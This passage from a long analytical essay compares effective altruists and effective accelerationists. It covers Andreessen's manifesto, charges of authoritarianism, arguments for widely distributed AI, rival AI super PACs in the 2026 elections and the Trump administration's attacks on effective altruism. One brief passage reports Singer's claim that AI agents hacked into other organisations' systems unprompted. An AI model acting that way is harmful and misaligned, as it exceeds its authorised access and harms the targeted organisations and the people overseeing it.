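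Many of Land's admirers seem to be in a similar position. In early 2026 about a hundred people gathered at a San Francisco mansion to hear him talk with Yarvin. Afterwards a group that included OpenAI and Anthropic employees followed him to a fire pit to ask about the fate of humanity. The reporter, whose article Kritik Bakis reposted, found them starstruck but noticed no particularly right-wing sympathies in their questions. Admiring a thinker in this way can still make his politics respectable. The organiser told the reporter that he would have thrown her out five years earlier, but "Now everything's different."

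### The politics of the manifesto

Andreessen bases his case for markets on what he calls Hayek's Knowledge Problem, after the economist Friedrich Hayek. The knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people. A baker knows what her customers like, and a miller knows what grain costs this week. Prices let them adjust to each other without anyone understanding the whole economy, but a central planner could never collect so much information in time. Andreessen concludes that central planning is "doomed to fail".

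This argument is strong against officials who decide how much bread to bake. It is much weaker against a law that forbids bakers to put chalk in the flour, because lawmakers can write that law without knowing how much bread anyone wants. Hayek accepted this difference, writing in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that a competitive economy can include limits on working hours and bans on certain poisons. A rule that requires AI developers to test their models for dangerous abilities is more like the ban on chalk than a five-year plan, though requiring a regulator to approve every new product would be closer to planning.

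The manifesto doesn't call for abolishing government. Andreessen says that markets create the wealth to pay for "basic research, social welfare programs, and national defense", and he sees no conflict between profits and a welfare system that protects the vulnerable. But he opposes a universal basic income, which he says would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state". These opinions support Meyer's description of the manifesto as political.

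Andreessen's complaint about experts sounds democratic. He attacks the "know-it-all credentialed expert worldview" as "unelected, and unaccountable", words that Cremer and Kemp might have used about the study of existential risk. The investors who decide which AI companies get money are also unelected. Andreessen would reply that investors suffer for their mistakes, whereas experts play God "with total insulation from the consequences". Investors do lose money when an investment fails, but not when a profitable product harms people who never bought it.

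The manifesto gives a long list of enemies, which it says are "not bad people – but rather bad ideas". The list includes authoritarianism, monopolies and censorship, but also "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety", the tech industry's name for keeping fraud and abuse off its platforms. Andreessen thinks people who hold these ideas suffer from resentment, and he promises to explain to them that their fears are unwarranted. He does not consider what should happen if voters listen to the explanation and still want AI regulated. A democrat would have to say that the voters should get their way until someone changes their minds, a principle the manifesto neither states nor denies.

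### Brock's charge of authoritarianism

Mike Brock, a former executive at the payments company Block, thinks the silence hides authoritarianism. His May 2025 Techdirt article, *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile*, calls the manifesto "21st century fascism in digital clothing". He argues that accelerationists treat the course of technology as inevitable, dismiss anyone who questions it as a "decel", and would let a few rich men decide humanity's future without democratic interference.

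Brock supports this with three quotations that he presents as the manifesto's central claims, but none of them appears in it. The first is that markets are the "proper determinant" of which technologies people create, and the second is against an unproductive "steady state". The third, which he calls the most telling, is "We are pro-civilization and thus we are focused on the private sector". The first two roughly resemble Andreessen's statements about free markets and stagnation, but the third does not resemble anything he wrote there. Brock uses it to show that Andreessen "explicitly rejects democratic oversight", which no sentence in the manifesto does.

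Brock could have cited better evidence from the real text. Andreessen writes that beauty exists only in struggle and that technology must be "a violent assault on the forces of the unknown", paraphrasing what he calls "a manifesto of a different time and place". The original is the *Futurist Manifesto* of 1909, by the Italian poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, who wrote "poetry" where Andreessen writes "technology". Andreessen also lists Marinetti among his patron saints. Marinetti glorified speed, machines and war, and in 1919 he helped to write the founding programme of Italian fascism.

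This supports Brock's remark that the manifesto shares fascism's love of speed and power. The resemblance doesn't make Andreessen a fascist. Italian fascists put the state above everything and banned other parties, while Andreessen names "statism" and "authoritarianism" as enemies. Someone who opposes both dictatorship and regulation is more likely to be a libertarian. The accelerationist Giulio Prisco, who calls himself a radical libertarian at heart, wrote in Turing Church that he was comfortable with the movement's "radically libertarian slant".

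The charge of determinism is more serious, but it fits some accelerationists better than others. Andreessen ends his manifesto with the physicist David Deutsch's statement that the future is "open, not predetermined". But the founders of e/acc ask people to follow the "will of the universe", and Land thinks human beings serve a process they cannot control. If physics has already fixed the right goal for civilisation, voters can choose only whether to help or get in the way. The founders never draw this conclusion, and they oppose rule by experts of every kind. But they claim to know from physics what a society should be for, a question that democracies leave to argument.

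### The case for many competing AIs

Accelerationists think the danger to democracy comes from their critics. In a conversation with Andreessen in early 2023, transcribed by diyhpl.us, bayeslord said that fear of tyranny had helped to start the movement. He had read Bostrom's essay about the vulnerable world, and the pandemic made the global policing it described seem more realistic to him. Meanwhile, he saw Bankman-Fried and others gaining money and political influence. "I just don't want to live in a panopticon," he said. Contrary to bayeslord's claim, Bostrom did not recommend one, but people who value democracy have good reason to share the fear.

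The argument for spreading AI widely runs as follows:

1. Advanced AI will give great power to whoever controls it.
2. Strict regulation would leave that control with governments and the few companies that can afford to comply.
3. A small group with such power could watch, manipulate and silence everyone else.
4. If many people and companies have AI of similar strength, they can protect themselves from one another and from the state.

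Therefore, open models, cheap computing and light regulation protect freedom better than central control does.

A company makes a model open by publishing its weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy, and neither the company nor a government can easily take it away. One speaker in the 2023 conversation was delighted that someone had recently leaked a model's weights online. Verdon's company hopes to make computing cheaper, which would let more people afford to run open models. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) asks in its title whether there should be a "Second Amendment for AI". The Second Amendment protects the American right to own weapons, which some supporters defend as a protection against tyrants.

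The founders also argue in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* that a system with one centre fails badly if someone corrupts that centre. Suppose, for illustration, that any body controlling advanced AI has a 10% chance of being tyrannical. If one body controls all of it, the chance of tyranny is 10%. If five independent bodies have equally strong systems, and any honest one can restrain the rest, tyranny requires all five to be tyrannical, and the chance of that is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

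But the chance that at least one of the five goes bad is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, and with fifty bodies it is over 99%. Spreading AI therefore makes a complete tyranny much less likely and a dangerous owner much more likely. Which effect matters more depends on what one bad owner can do before the others stop him. Other people's AI can answer propaganda, but they may have no time to respond if he can design a disease that spreads faster than anyone can make a vaccine. Bostrom had the same worry about bombs that anybody could make.

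People on both sides of the quarrel share part of the accelerationists' fear of concentrated power. The Forethought researchers who studied AI-enabled coups also want several institutions, though not everyone, to have the best systems. Vitalik Buterin, founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, dislikes concentrated power as much as Verdon does, but since 2023 he has argued for prioritizing technologies that help people defend themselves. The two men debated the subject in a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), starting with whether anyone can or should steer AI's progress.

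The weakest step in the accelerationists' argument is the assumption that light regulation would spread AI. Training the most advanced models is so expensive that competition may leave only a few companies able to do it. Most other people would then depend on those companies to publish their models' weights, and a company that publishes one model can keep the next one secret. Markets often prevent monopolies, as Andreessen says, but governments have also had to break monopolies up. A government that wanted many people to have powerful AI might have to pay for public computing or force large companies to share.

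Verdon's political example in the 2023 conversation was the pandemic. He said China imposed one policy on the whole country, while American states tried different policies and learned from one another, which limited the damage to the economy. The economy isn't the only measure of success, and more than a million Americans died of COVID-19. But the example shows well why having many decision-makers can help, and it hardly suits a movement hostile to democracy, because elected governors made those decisions.

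### A town and a data centre

Access to a technology doesn't give people a vote on it. For example, a company might want to build a 300-megawatt data centre, which would use about as much electricity as 250,000 American homes, in a town of 20,000 people. The company might offer the town $20 million a year in taxes, or $1,000 per resident. In return, residents would put up with new power lines, constant noise and heavy use of the local water supply.

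If every resident had a free, open model on a laptop, they could use it to study the company's plans and write letters to the newspaper. That would help, but it would give them no say in whether the company builds. The town council could refuse permission or demand quieter cooling equipment, even if nobody in the town had ever used AI. Residents who disagreed with the council's decision could vote against the councillors at the next election.

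Residents could also sell their houses and leave, the remedy Land prefers. But if the noise has cut the price of a house by $30,000, the owner pays that much to escape a decision he had no part in. A company could compensate the residents instead, and accelerationists might prefer this because it resembles a market. Someone would still have to decide when the offer was high enough. Requiring every household to accept would let one stubborn owner stop the project, while requiring only half to accept would amount to holding a vote.

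Accelerationists fairly reply that a town can use its vote selfishly. Millions of people elsewhere might benefit from cheaper AI but can't vote for the town council. Local vetoes have kept many cities short of housing in the same way, and "vetocracy" is on Andreessen's list of enemies. But the usual remedy is a state or national law, and elected politicians make those too. Andreessen also writes that he believes in "local knowledge, the people with actual information making decisions", and the people who live next door know how loud the cooling fans are.

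Verdon defends the very rich with a different idea of voting. "I'm for billionaires," he said in the Lex Fridman interview, calling them "kind of proof-of-stake voting", as Fortune (2023) reported. Under proof of stake, which some cryptocurrencies use, people who put up more of the currency have a better chance of being chosen to confirm transactions. If the town similarly gave out votes in proportion to property, and its 8,000 houses were worth $300,000 each, the houses would count for $2.4 billion. A data centre worth $5 billion would give the company about two thirds of the votes, enough to win every time.

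Verdon meant the phrase as a loose comparison and did not propose running towns this way. A billionaire can also spend his own money on rockets without overriding anyone's vote. Still, the comparison shows that Verdon prefers to let people who have made money decide where society goes next. When their decisions affect people who have no such stake, private wealth settles a public question, as it does when a foundation reshapes a city's schools. Although Verdon's billionaires don't claim to be philanthropists, Reich's complaint about foundations would apply to them too.

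### The doctrine and the industry

Founders of technology companies disliked regulation long before e/acc existed. In 2019 the political scientists David Broockman and Neil Malhotra and the journalist Gregory Ferenstein published a survey of more than 600 technology entrepreneurs, along with surveys of campaign donors and the general public. The entrepreneurs held an unusual combination of views. Like many Democrats, they supported redistribution to the poor, liberal social policies and free trade, but they were much closer to Republicans in opposing the regulation of business and labour.

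The researchers also surveyed computer science and biology students at Stanford. The computer science students already showed some of the same distrust of regulation, which suggests that people bring these views to the industry as well as learning them there. Self-interest alone doesn't explain the pattern well, since many of the entrepreneurs supported higher taxes on people like themselves.

In 2021, the sociologists Hilke Brockmann, Wiebke Drews and John Torpey looked at the 100 richest people in technology, according to Forbes, and found 30 with verified Twitter accounts. They used software to compare 49,790 tweets from these accounts with the same number from ordinary American users. The rich users held more meritocratic views, meaning that they were more inclined to see success as a reward for talent and effort. Unlike the ordinary users, they also tended to deny a connection between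 money and democracy. The researchers called the rich users' attitude to democracy contradictory.

This study analyzed public language and did not ask the thirty about their views on elections. Rich people also choose their public words carefully, and software that counts words can miss jokes. The survey of entrepreneurs is better evidence of what people believe, but its questions covered policy, not whether voters should have the final say. The results of both studies are also dated. QOSHE reports that prominent accelerationists gave money and loud support to Donald Trump in the 2024 election, which few of the entrepreneurs in the earlier survey would have expected to do.

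Still, e/acc is probably not to blame for the industry's dislike of regulation, because the movement did not exist until 2022. One of its founders, bayeslord, said in the conversation transcribed by diyhpl.us that the beliefs "were already there in a lot of people" and that he and his friends had only given them a label.

But a label can change how people behave. Mother Jones points out that someone who puts "e/acc" beside his name tells investors and employers that he is one of them. The doctrine also turns the old dislike of regulation into a moral position. The founders in the 2019 survey could regard a new rule as an expensive nuisance and accept it when they lost the vote. Someone who believes Andreessen's claim that slowing AI is a form of murder will find it harder to accept losing that vote.

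## Whether the two camps are really opponents

If effective altruists and accelerationists were nearly alike, their quarrels should be mild and they should act similarly in politics. In 2023 there was little evidence to test this, because the two sides mostly insulted each other online. By the end of 2026, rich people and companies close to the two movements had spent tens of millions of dollars on rival campaigns in American elections, and the Trump administration had attacked effective altruism by name.

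### State laws and a national rulebook

The most practical disagreement is over who should write the rules for AI in the United States. Federal law overrides conflicting state laws, and Congress can bar states from regulating many subjects, which is called pre-emption. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two campaign networks on opposite sides of this question. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides the states' AI laws. Public First, which started a few months later to oppose it, wants stronger safeguards.

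There is a fair case for one national set of AI rules. If each of the fifty states made AI developers pass its own $200,000 safety test, even a small start-up would have to spend $10 million on tests to sell across the country. A single national test would cost $200,000 and could be just as strict. National rules would also protect people in states that had passed no law of their own.

But a national rulebook can also require very little. If Congress required no tests and barred the states from requiring any, developers would save the whole $10 million and nobody would have to check their models. A network that wants light regulation presumably hopes for something closer to this, so its opponents have good reason to ask what the rulebook would contain.

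Longtermists have no principled reason to prefer state regulation. Someone who fears extinction should welcome a strict federal law that replaced fifty weak state laws. Federal pre-emption is harder for accelerationists to defend on principle. The founders of e/acc argue that regulation does harm by reducing variety, and Verdon praised American states for trying different policies during the pandemic and learning from one another. A single rulebook would end such experiments. Accelerationists could reply that they want variety among companies, and that fifty sets of rules hinder it. That position is sensible, but it doesn't depend on e/acc's ideas about thermodynamics, and any company that sells in all fifty states might hold it.

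### A primary in New York

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's measure to regulate AI. In June 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District. Both networks work through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on an election as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate.

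Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million for the race and reports that the networks spent $50.7 million on all the primaries. About two fifths of the money therefore went to the contest for one of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives.

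Leading the Future helped to defeat Bores, but he finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Public First lost after outspending its rival by nearly two to one. Bores said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Lasher's campaign fits that claim, though losing candidates usually look for some good in the result.

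The two networks disagreed strongly enough to spend more than $20 million cancelling out each other's advertisements, which donors who secretly wanted the same outcome would have had no reason to do. A critic could still object that people with money in AI paid for both sets of advertisements, and that voters had less chance to hear from anyone else. That would be a serious complaint about private money in politics, but it would apply even if the two networks disagreed about everything.

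### The general election

The networks were much more cautious in the autumn. Shortly before the November vote, Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million at that stage, mostly on safe seats.

A political group that funds a candidate who is going to win anyway doesn't change the result, but it can earn the winner's goodwill and a good record to advertise. Molly White, who made the first direct comparison of the two movements in 2023, now tracks the technology industry's political spending. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that served as a model for the AI groups, used this tactic. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

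Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive general-election race was in South Carolina, where two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Stan reports that most of the Republicans either network supported in the closest races also lost. Voters sided against AI data centres in 40 of the 41 ballot measures on them that day.

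White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side the cryptocurrency and AI super PACs supported had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. By her count, the AI groups spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress, and the cryptocurrency industry spent $170 million. Because most of the money came from the cryptocurrency industry, these results can't show how the AI groups did alone.

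Sam Altman concluded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Rick Claypool of the campaign finance watchdog Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". The results are good evidence that rich donors could not simply choose the next Congress. They are a weaker answer to the complaint that the donors tried, and the money may have had effects that don't show up in election results. A politician who has watched two networks spend more than $20 million on one primary may hesitate to propose a law on AI.

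### The donors and the movements

Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million. An American may give at most $3,500 directly to a candidate per election, so more than 7,000 people would have to give the maximum to match either man. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among the network's largest donors.

Andreessen calls himself an accelerationist, but giving money to the same network doesn't make the Brockmans accelerationists. OpenAI has connections to both camps. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of effective altruism, gave the company $30 million in 2017. In September 2026 Altman publicly supported slowing AI down, while OpenAI's president was funding a campaign for light regulation. Neither man's position represents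 OpenAI as a whole, let alone a movement.

On the other side, Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic also gave millions to a nonprofit associated with the network, on the condition that none of it be spent on elections. The condition may matter less than it seems, because a group that receives money for research and publicity can sometimes shift its other money to elections.

Anthropic had early ties to effective altruism, but a company may also support regulation because it expects to profit from it, as Andreessen says "bootleggers" do. Some of the people who most want AI regulated don't regard Anthropic as an ally, as the November protest outside its headquarters showed.

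Mathur (2026), in *P(doom)*, suspects that effective altruists who ask for a regulator expect to serve on it. One of his examples is Jaan Tallinn, an investor who said he was "completely terrified" by the direction of the industry and who could make billions of dollars from his stake in Anthropic. Tallinn says he invests because he is afraid of AI, not to profit from it. Outsiders can compare the laws he supports with what would make his shares most valuable, though they can't check his motives.

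Mathur also thinks both camps make an assumption about the power of AI that the public doesn't fully share. A Politico poll counts against this, because 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity (Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*).

Voters can look up many of the large donors but may find it harder to learn where the money went. Bot Mutiny, summarising Sledge's analysis, reports that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. The network did not respond to a request for comment.

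### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

In mid-September 2026 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. The events of the previous few days explain the post fairly well, although Gyauch-Lewis thought it "seemingly unprompted". On Saturday 12 September, Amodei had called for AI companies to slow down together, and the heads of several rivals had agreed. On Monday, President Trump told Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, that robots would not take over and that "the whole thing is a hoax".

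Gold (2026) reported in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. By Tuesday the department had published its post. Emil Michael, an under secretary there, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's "AI czar" and still advised him, argued that organisations linked to effective altruism belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex". On Wednesday an account linked to the department posted a picture of Trump raising his fist, with a caption saying the United States would "NEVER be an effective altruist country".

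The hostility started earlier, in a dispute with Anthropic. On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access" to the company's models for every lawful purpose. He accused Anthropic of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism while trying to force the military to submit. Peacock (2026) reposted the statement the same day in *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk*. Forlini quotes it beside the September posts, which came more than six months later.

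Forlini says the administration resisted regulation because officials feared losing ground to China and feared that slower AI development would bring down the stock market. Attacking effective altruism was a way to discredit a much more common worry about AI. Few voters had heard of the movement, about 70% of its members lean left, and some of its causes are easy to mock. Attacking everyone who worried about AI would have meant attacking a large part of the public, including many Republicans.

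The next week, the memo attacking the Amodeis for their connections to the movement began circulating in the White House. Its author, who didn't work there, accused effective altruists of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". According to Curi and Caputo, the author also mentioned abortion and veganism, without directly connecting either to Amodei.

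Counting everyone equally is different from putting foreigners first. If saving a life costs $5,000 in Malawi and a hundred times as much in Ohio, a donor who values the two lives equally will send the money to Malawi, and would send it to Ohio if the prices were reversed. But most people think they owe more to their own families and fellow citizens than to strangers. The memo identifies a real moral disagreement but describes the other side unfairly.

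People who don't support Trump also criticized effective altruism. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs are "crazy" and "dangerous". Futrelle (2026) argued in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, published in The Nation, that the movement's excesses were far worse than the doomerism Trump complained of.

The administration and e/acc both want AI developed quickly and dislike "doomers", but their principles differ. Accelerationists want markets in charge, so they think a company should be free to set the terms on which it sells its models, and a customer who dislikes the terms should go elsewhere. Hegseth instead called Anthropic's terms a betrayal and declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. A consistent accelerationist would have taken Anthropic's side in February, even if he disliked its views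 on safety. The government's attack shows that effective altruists have powerful opponents, but it is weaker evidence about their quarrel with accelerationists.

### How effective altruists answered

Peter Singer answered the Defense Department on 20 October in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Singer, 2026). He wrote that effective altruists had directed $1.4 billion to charities assessed by evaluators such as GiveWell, and that this should save more than 340,000 lives. That is about $4,100 a life. He contrasted this with the administration's cuts to foreign aid, which he said had probably caused hundreds of thousands of preventable deaths.

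Singer argued that effective altruists had been right about AI early. They warned a decade ago that AI would not necessarily do what people wanted, he said, and in 2026 agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into other organisations' systems. He added that more than two thirds of Americans were concerned about the pace of AI, so the administration, rather than effective altruists, was out of step with the public. He also said that he was not a doomer and believed AI could go well.

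The hacks are good evidence that AI agents can do harm that nobody asked for. They are weaker evidence that AI will kill everyone, because a system can break its instructions without being able to escape human control permanently. The poll doesn't show much support for effective altruism, since someone may want AI to slow down because she fears for her job, yet think it absurd to give a tenth of her income to strangers. But Singer is right that the movement's best-known demand is now popular, which makes it harder to accuse effective altruists of forcing their fears on an unwilling public.

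The movement's organisations were more conciliatory. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, said that "our ideas are just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes". According to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), he blamed the trouble partly on poor explanation and saw the attention as an opportunity. He was encouraged by attendance at a New York conference in October, after several bad years for the movement following the collapse of FTX.

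Robinson also denied that effective altruism was the same thing as AI safety. He said AI got the most emphasis, but global health and development had received much more money for many years. This is hard to reconcile with Jacob Davis's finding that Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, spent about three times as much on long-term risks as on global health and development in 2025. They could both be right if Robinson was including earlier years and the many smaller donors who give through GiveWell.

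Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, thought it was good that effective altruism had no leader or spokesman, even though "sometimes the story doesn't get told". The lack of a leader makes the movement an easy target, since nobody can speak for all its members or disown the strangest of them. It also means that nobody could have made a deal with the White House on their behalf.

### What a bitter quarrel can prove

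Some critics think fierce conflict is to be expected between closely related movements. In *Effective Altruism, AI, and Heresy*, Johnson (2026) treats the rationalists, the internet community that helped start the worry about AI, as a religious movement waiting for a "Machine God". In his account, some of them expect heaven and want to hasten it, while others expect hell. They fight as believers do over heresy, because each side thinks the other has betrayed the truth that matters most.

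If Johnson is right, it was a mistake to predict that nearly identical movements would quarrel only mildly. But critics can't treat both friendship and hatred between the two sides as evidence of a shared faith. A more useful question is what each side would do if it won. In the fifteenth century the houses of York and Lancaster, two branches of one royal family, fought for thirty years over the English throne. They hated each other, but most farmers could expect to live under much the same laws whichever house won.

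The prediction of mild conflict fails because the two movements want opposite things from the law, regardless of how angry they are at each other. Longtermists who fear AI want governments to inspect, license or even ban the most advanced systems, while accelerationists want governments not to interfere. Which side wins would affect whether and how a developer could train a new model.

The comparison with York and Lancaster fits the campaign networks a little better. Public First wants stricter rules than Leading the Future does, but its backers include a company building some of the most powerful AI in the world. Whichever network wins, the same few companies might still lead the industry, though under different rules.

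Johnson thinks neither kind of rationalist can imagine avoiding the danger altogether by not building such machines. That may be true of some people at Anthropic, but it isn't true of the protesters who demanded a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI, or of Mowshowitz, who thinks the only workable alternative to handing over control is not to build superintelligence. Johnson also says effective altruists spend on threats to the whole species instead of on saving poor people's lives, which is wrong about the donors who give through GiveWell.

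### Similar methods

The prediction that the two camps would behave alike is more accurate. Each camp's campaign network relies heavily on a few rich donors and has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Rob Reich's complaint about foundations, that voters can't remove the people in charge, applies to both networks.

But super PACs are so common among wealthy American interest groups, including cryptocurrency companies and pro-Israel donors, that using one is weak evidence that two movements are related. Suppose, to invent some figures, that a movement closely related to e/acc would use super PACs 95% of the time, and an unrelated movement with the same money would use them 90% of the time. If effective altruism's allies use them, the odds that the two movements are related should then rise by only about 6%, since 95 ÷ 90 is about 1.06.

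Effective altruists also put far more money into grants than into elections. Coefficient Giving is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. That is about 25 times what all the AI super PACs spent on House and Senate races. Much of the grant money goes to health and animal welfare, but grants can also influence public policy by funding the think tanks and fellowships that Davis complained about. Paying researchers for ten years may affect which laws governments consider reasonable more than buying advertisements for a month.

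Some effective altruists think members of the movement should do more in elections. One blog post, *American effective altruists should probably donate to political candidates*, argues for this partly because Trump is gathering power in the executive branch. That reason is a concern for democracy, and the legal limit on gifts to a candidate keeps any one donor's influence small. Such a gift is quite different from a cheque for $25 million, although both use private money to affect a public decision.

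Accelerationists and their allies have come closer to power than effective altruists have. Sacks, an investor, became a presidential adviser on AI. Mathur describes Andreessen as a Trump adviser too, but wrongly calls him a founder of e/acc. Neither role proves that accelerationist philosophy guides the government. Sacks could oppose AI regulation for the same reasons as many other investors, without sharing the goal of moving civilisation up the Kardashev scale. Still, in September 2026 one of the president's advisers was denouncing "doomers" and the Defense Department was using effective altruism's name as an insult.

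On 29 September, about two weeks after the Defense Department's first post, companies from both sides of the quarrel signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. A company might sign such an agreement because it wants regulation and thinks this is a start, or because it hopes voluntary promises will make a law unnecessary. In either case, it has good commercial reasons to stay on friendly terms with a president who can buy its products or restrict them. The shared signatures are therefore weak evidence that the movements agree.

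## How the comparison was received

Critics of the technology industry took up the comparison within days. On 26 November 2023 Ben Werdmuller, who writes about technology, recommended the Citation Needed essay on his own site and described both doctrines as "selfishness disguised as higher-minded philosophies". In December Paris Marx, another critic of the industry, interviewed Torres for *How Effective Accelerationism Divides Silicon Valley*, an episode of Tech Won't Save Us. On 12 December, the day The Economist published Farrell's version, Torres recorded an episode of Nonzero with the journalist Robert Wright, and they spent about eleven minutes discussing whether doomers and accelerationists are "more aligned than it seems".

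In January 2024 the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman combined White's and Torres's arguments for general readers in Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence*. He used the TESCREAL bundle to explain both doomers and accelerationists, and credited White with a suspicion of any philosophy that encourages rich people to get richer. He added his own argument that people are bad at solving problems far from their own experience, as many failures in international development suggest, and so should be humble about plans for the distant future. This is a better objection to choosing future people's values than to preventing extinction, which doesn't require knowing what future people will want.

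Another early supporter, a columnist for the cryptocurrency publication Unchained, extended the comparison to democracy, which White had not done. The November 2023 column called the two factions branches of one Silicon Valley ideology, with flaws that "ultimately sum out to authoritarianism". The columnist's reasons were that effective altruists relied on central authority and that a completely free market would probably give one company a monopoly on AI. The second reason concerns what accelerationist policies might cause, so accelerationists who hate monopolies could be wrong about the effects of a free market without being authoritarian.

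### A difference that White left out

On 27 November readers of the Citation Needed essay argued about it on MetaFilter, a discussion site. An engineer among them thought White had missed an "extremely significant difference" between the two philosophies because she disliked some effective altruists. The engineer wrote that effective altruism tries to teach compassion for strangers to people who don't naturally feel much of it, and that it had led to real improvements. Effective accelerationism, in the engineer's view, had "literally 0 room for compassion" because its followers want to reach the future as quickly as possible without asking what would be good for the public.

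Most of the replies were unsympathetic. One reader said that effective altruists often direct their compassion at "extremely hypothetical future people". Another, who had worked in philanthropy, said that learning to be good to others means talking to them. Readers marked that reply as a favourite 51 times and the engineer's comment nine times, but the readers of one website are not a representative sample of the public.

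The engineer's objection is a good one against White, because a doctrine that requires rich people to care about a stranger's child is more demanding than one that doesn't. The reply about hypothetical people is fair to some longtermists but not to a donor who buys malaria nets. But "literally 0 room" goes too far, because Andreessen's argument about people whom AI could have saved is an appeal to compassion, whatever his motives, and many casual accelerationists just want everyone to live longer. The objection is weaker against Torres and Farrell, since a kind person and a callous one can hope for the same future or hold the same faith.

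Another commenter accused White of using "guilt by distant association" to blame everyone in each movement for its worst people. White had acknowledged that some effective altruists give generously and live modestly. But she supported her general claims mostly with the conduct of Bankman-Fried, Andreessen and the buyers of a manor house, so the complaint is fair when readers apply those claims to ordinary members.

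### More than two sides

The engineer wanted White to separate the two movements more clearly. White was more worried that people would mistake the movements' quarrel for the whole debate about AI. She ended her essay by saying there were "far more than two sides to this story", and pointed to the researchers Timnit Gebru, Alex Hanna, Margaret Mitchell and Emily Bender. In a footnote, she added that the vast majority of people who care about responsible AI are not effective altruists.

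Doctorow tried to describe what these other people want. In Pluralistic he praised the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a small non-profit, for using a language model on the files of wrongful convictions in New Orleans. The model identified police officers and their roles, which helped efforts to free innocent prisoners. He objected to other automated systems, such as the one the insurer Cigna uses to deny claims. Doctorow thinks the important question is whether the people who build and use a system treat others as worthy of respect or as instruments. A person could answer that for both systems without an opinion about AGI.

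Doctorow compared critics like himself to Red Jacket, a Native American leader who refused to let Christian missionaries preach to his people. Red Jacket took Christians' disagreements among themselves as evidence against their claim to have the one true faith. The comparison helps Doctorow less than he thinks, because Red Jacket's argument depended on taking those disagreements seriously, while Doctorow says the disagreement between doomers and accelerationists hardly matters.

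Zuckerman's example of a neglected question was whose writing AI learns from. He described an analysis of text from 15 million websites that Google and Meta had used to train models. The text's leading sources included Google's patent database, Wikipedia and English-language newspapers, so it gave far more weight to rich countries, especially the United States and Britain. Yudkowsky's fears and Andreessen's hopes would not help a developer decide whose writing to add.

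The political theorist Jodi Dean blamed the left itself for some of this neglect. In *Missing from the Future* (2026), written after she read Hao's book, she said the left "isn't even present in the Silicon Valley battle between boomers and doomers". Hegseth had just declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Dean noticed that the public was being asked which billionaire's company should supply the American military. She wrote that the left, meanwhile, was absorbed in local campaigns against data centres and had little to say beyond the environment and the cost of living.

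Dean listed six possible responses to AI: "ignore, refuse, adapt, embrace, regulate, or seize". She thought ignoring it was impossible and seizing it would need a communist revolution, so the left had to choose among the other four. She praised Hao's history but doubted Hao's suggestion that smaller, more widely distributed AI models would be better. People had made similar promises about the early Web, but it made a few owners enormously rich.

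Dean's criticism of the local campaigns applies even when they succeed, because a town that rejects a data centre has not decided who will own the most powerful models or what they will do.

### Religion in law and in the news

In *AI Regulation and the Risk of Ideological Capture* (Canopy Forum, October 2025), Isaac Barnes May, a fellow at Yale Law School, drew on Hao, Becker, Gebru and Torres. May applied their ideas to effective altruists and rationalists but did not discuss e/acc by name.

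May argued that effective altruism and the beliefs close to it are religious in the eyes of American law. He used a test from a 1979 case about Transcendental Meditation, in which a judge proposed three questions:

1. Does the belief system deal with ultimate concerns, such as the origin and fate of the world?
2. Does it offer comprehensive answers?
3. Does it have outward signs of religion, such as rituals or clergy?

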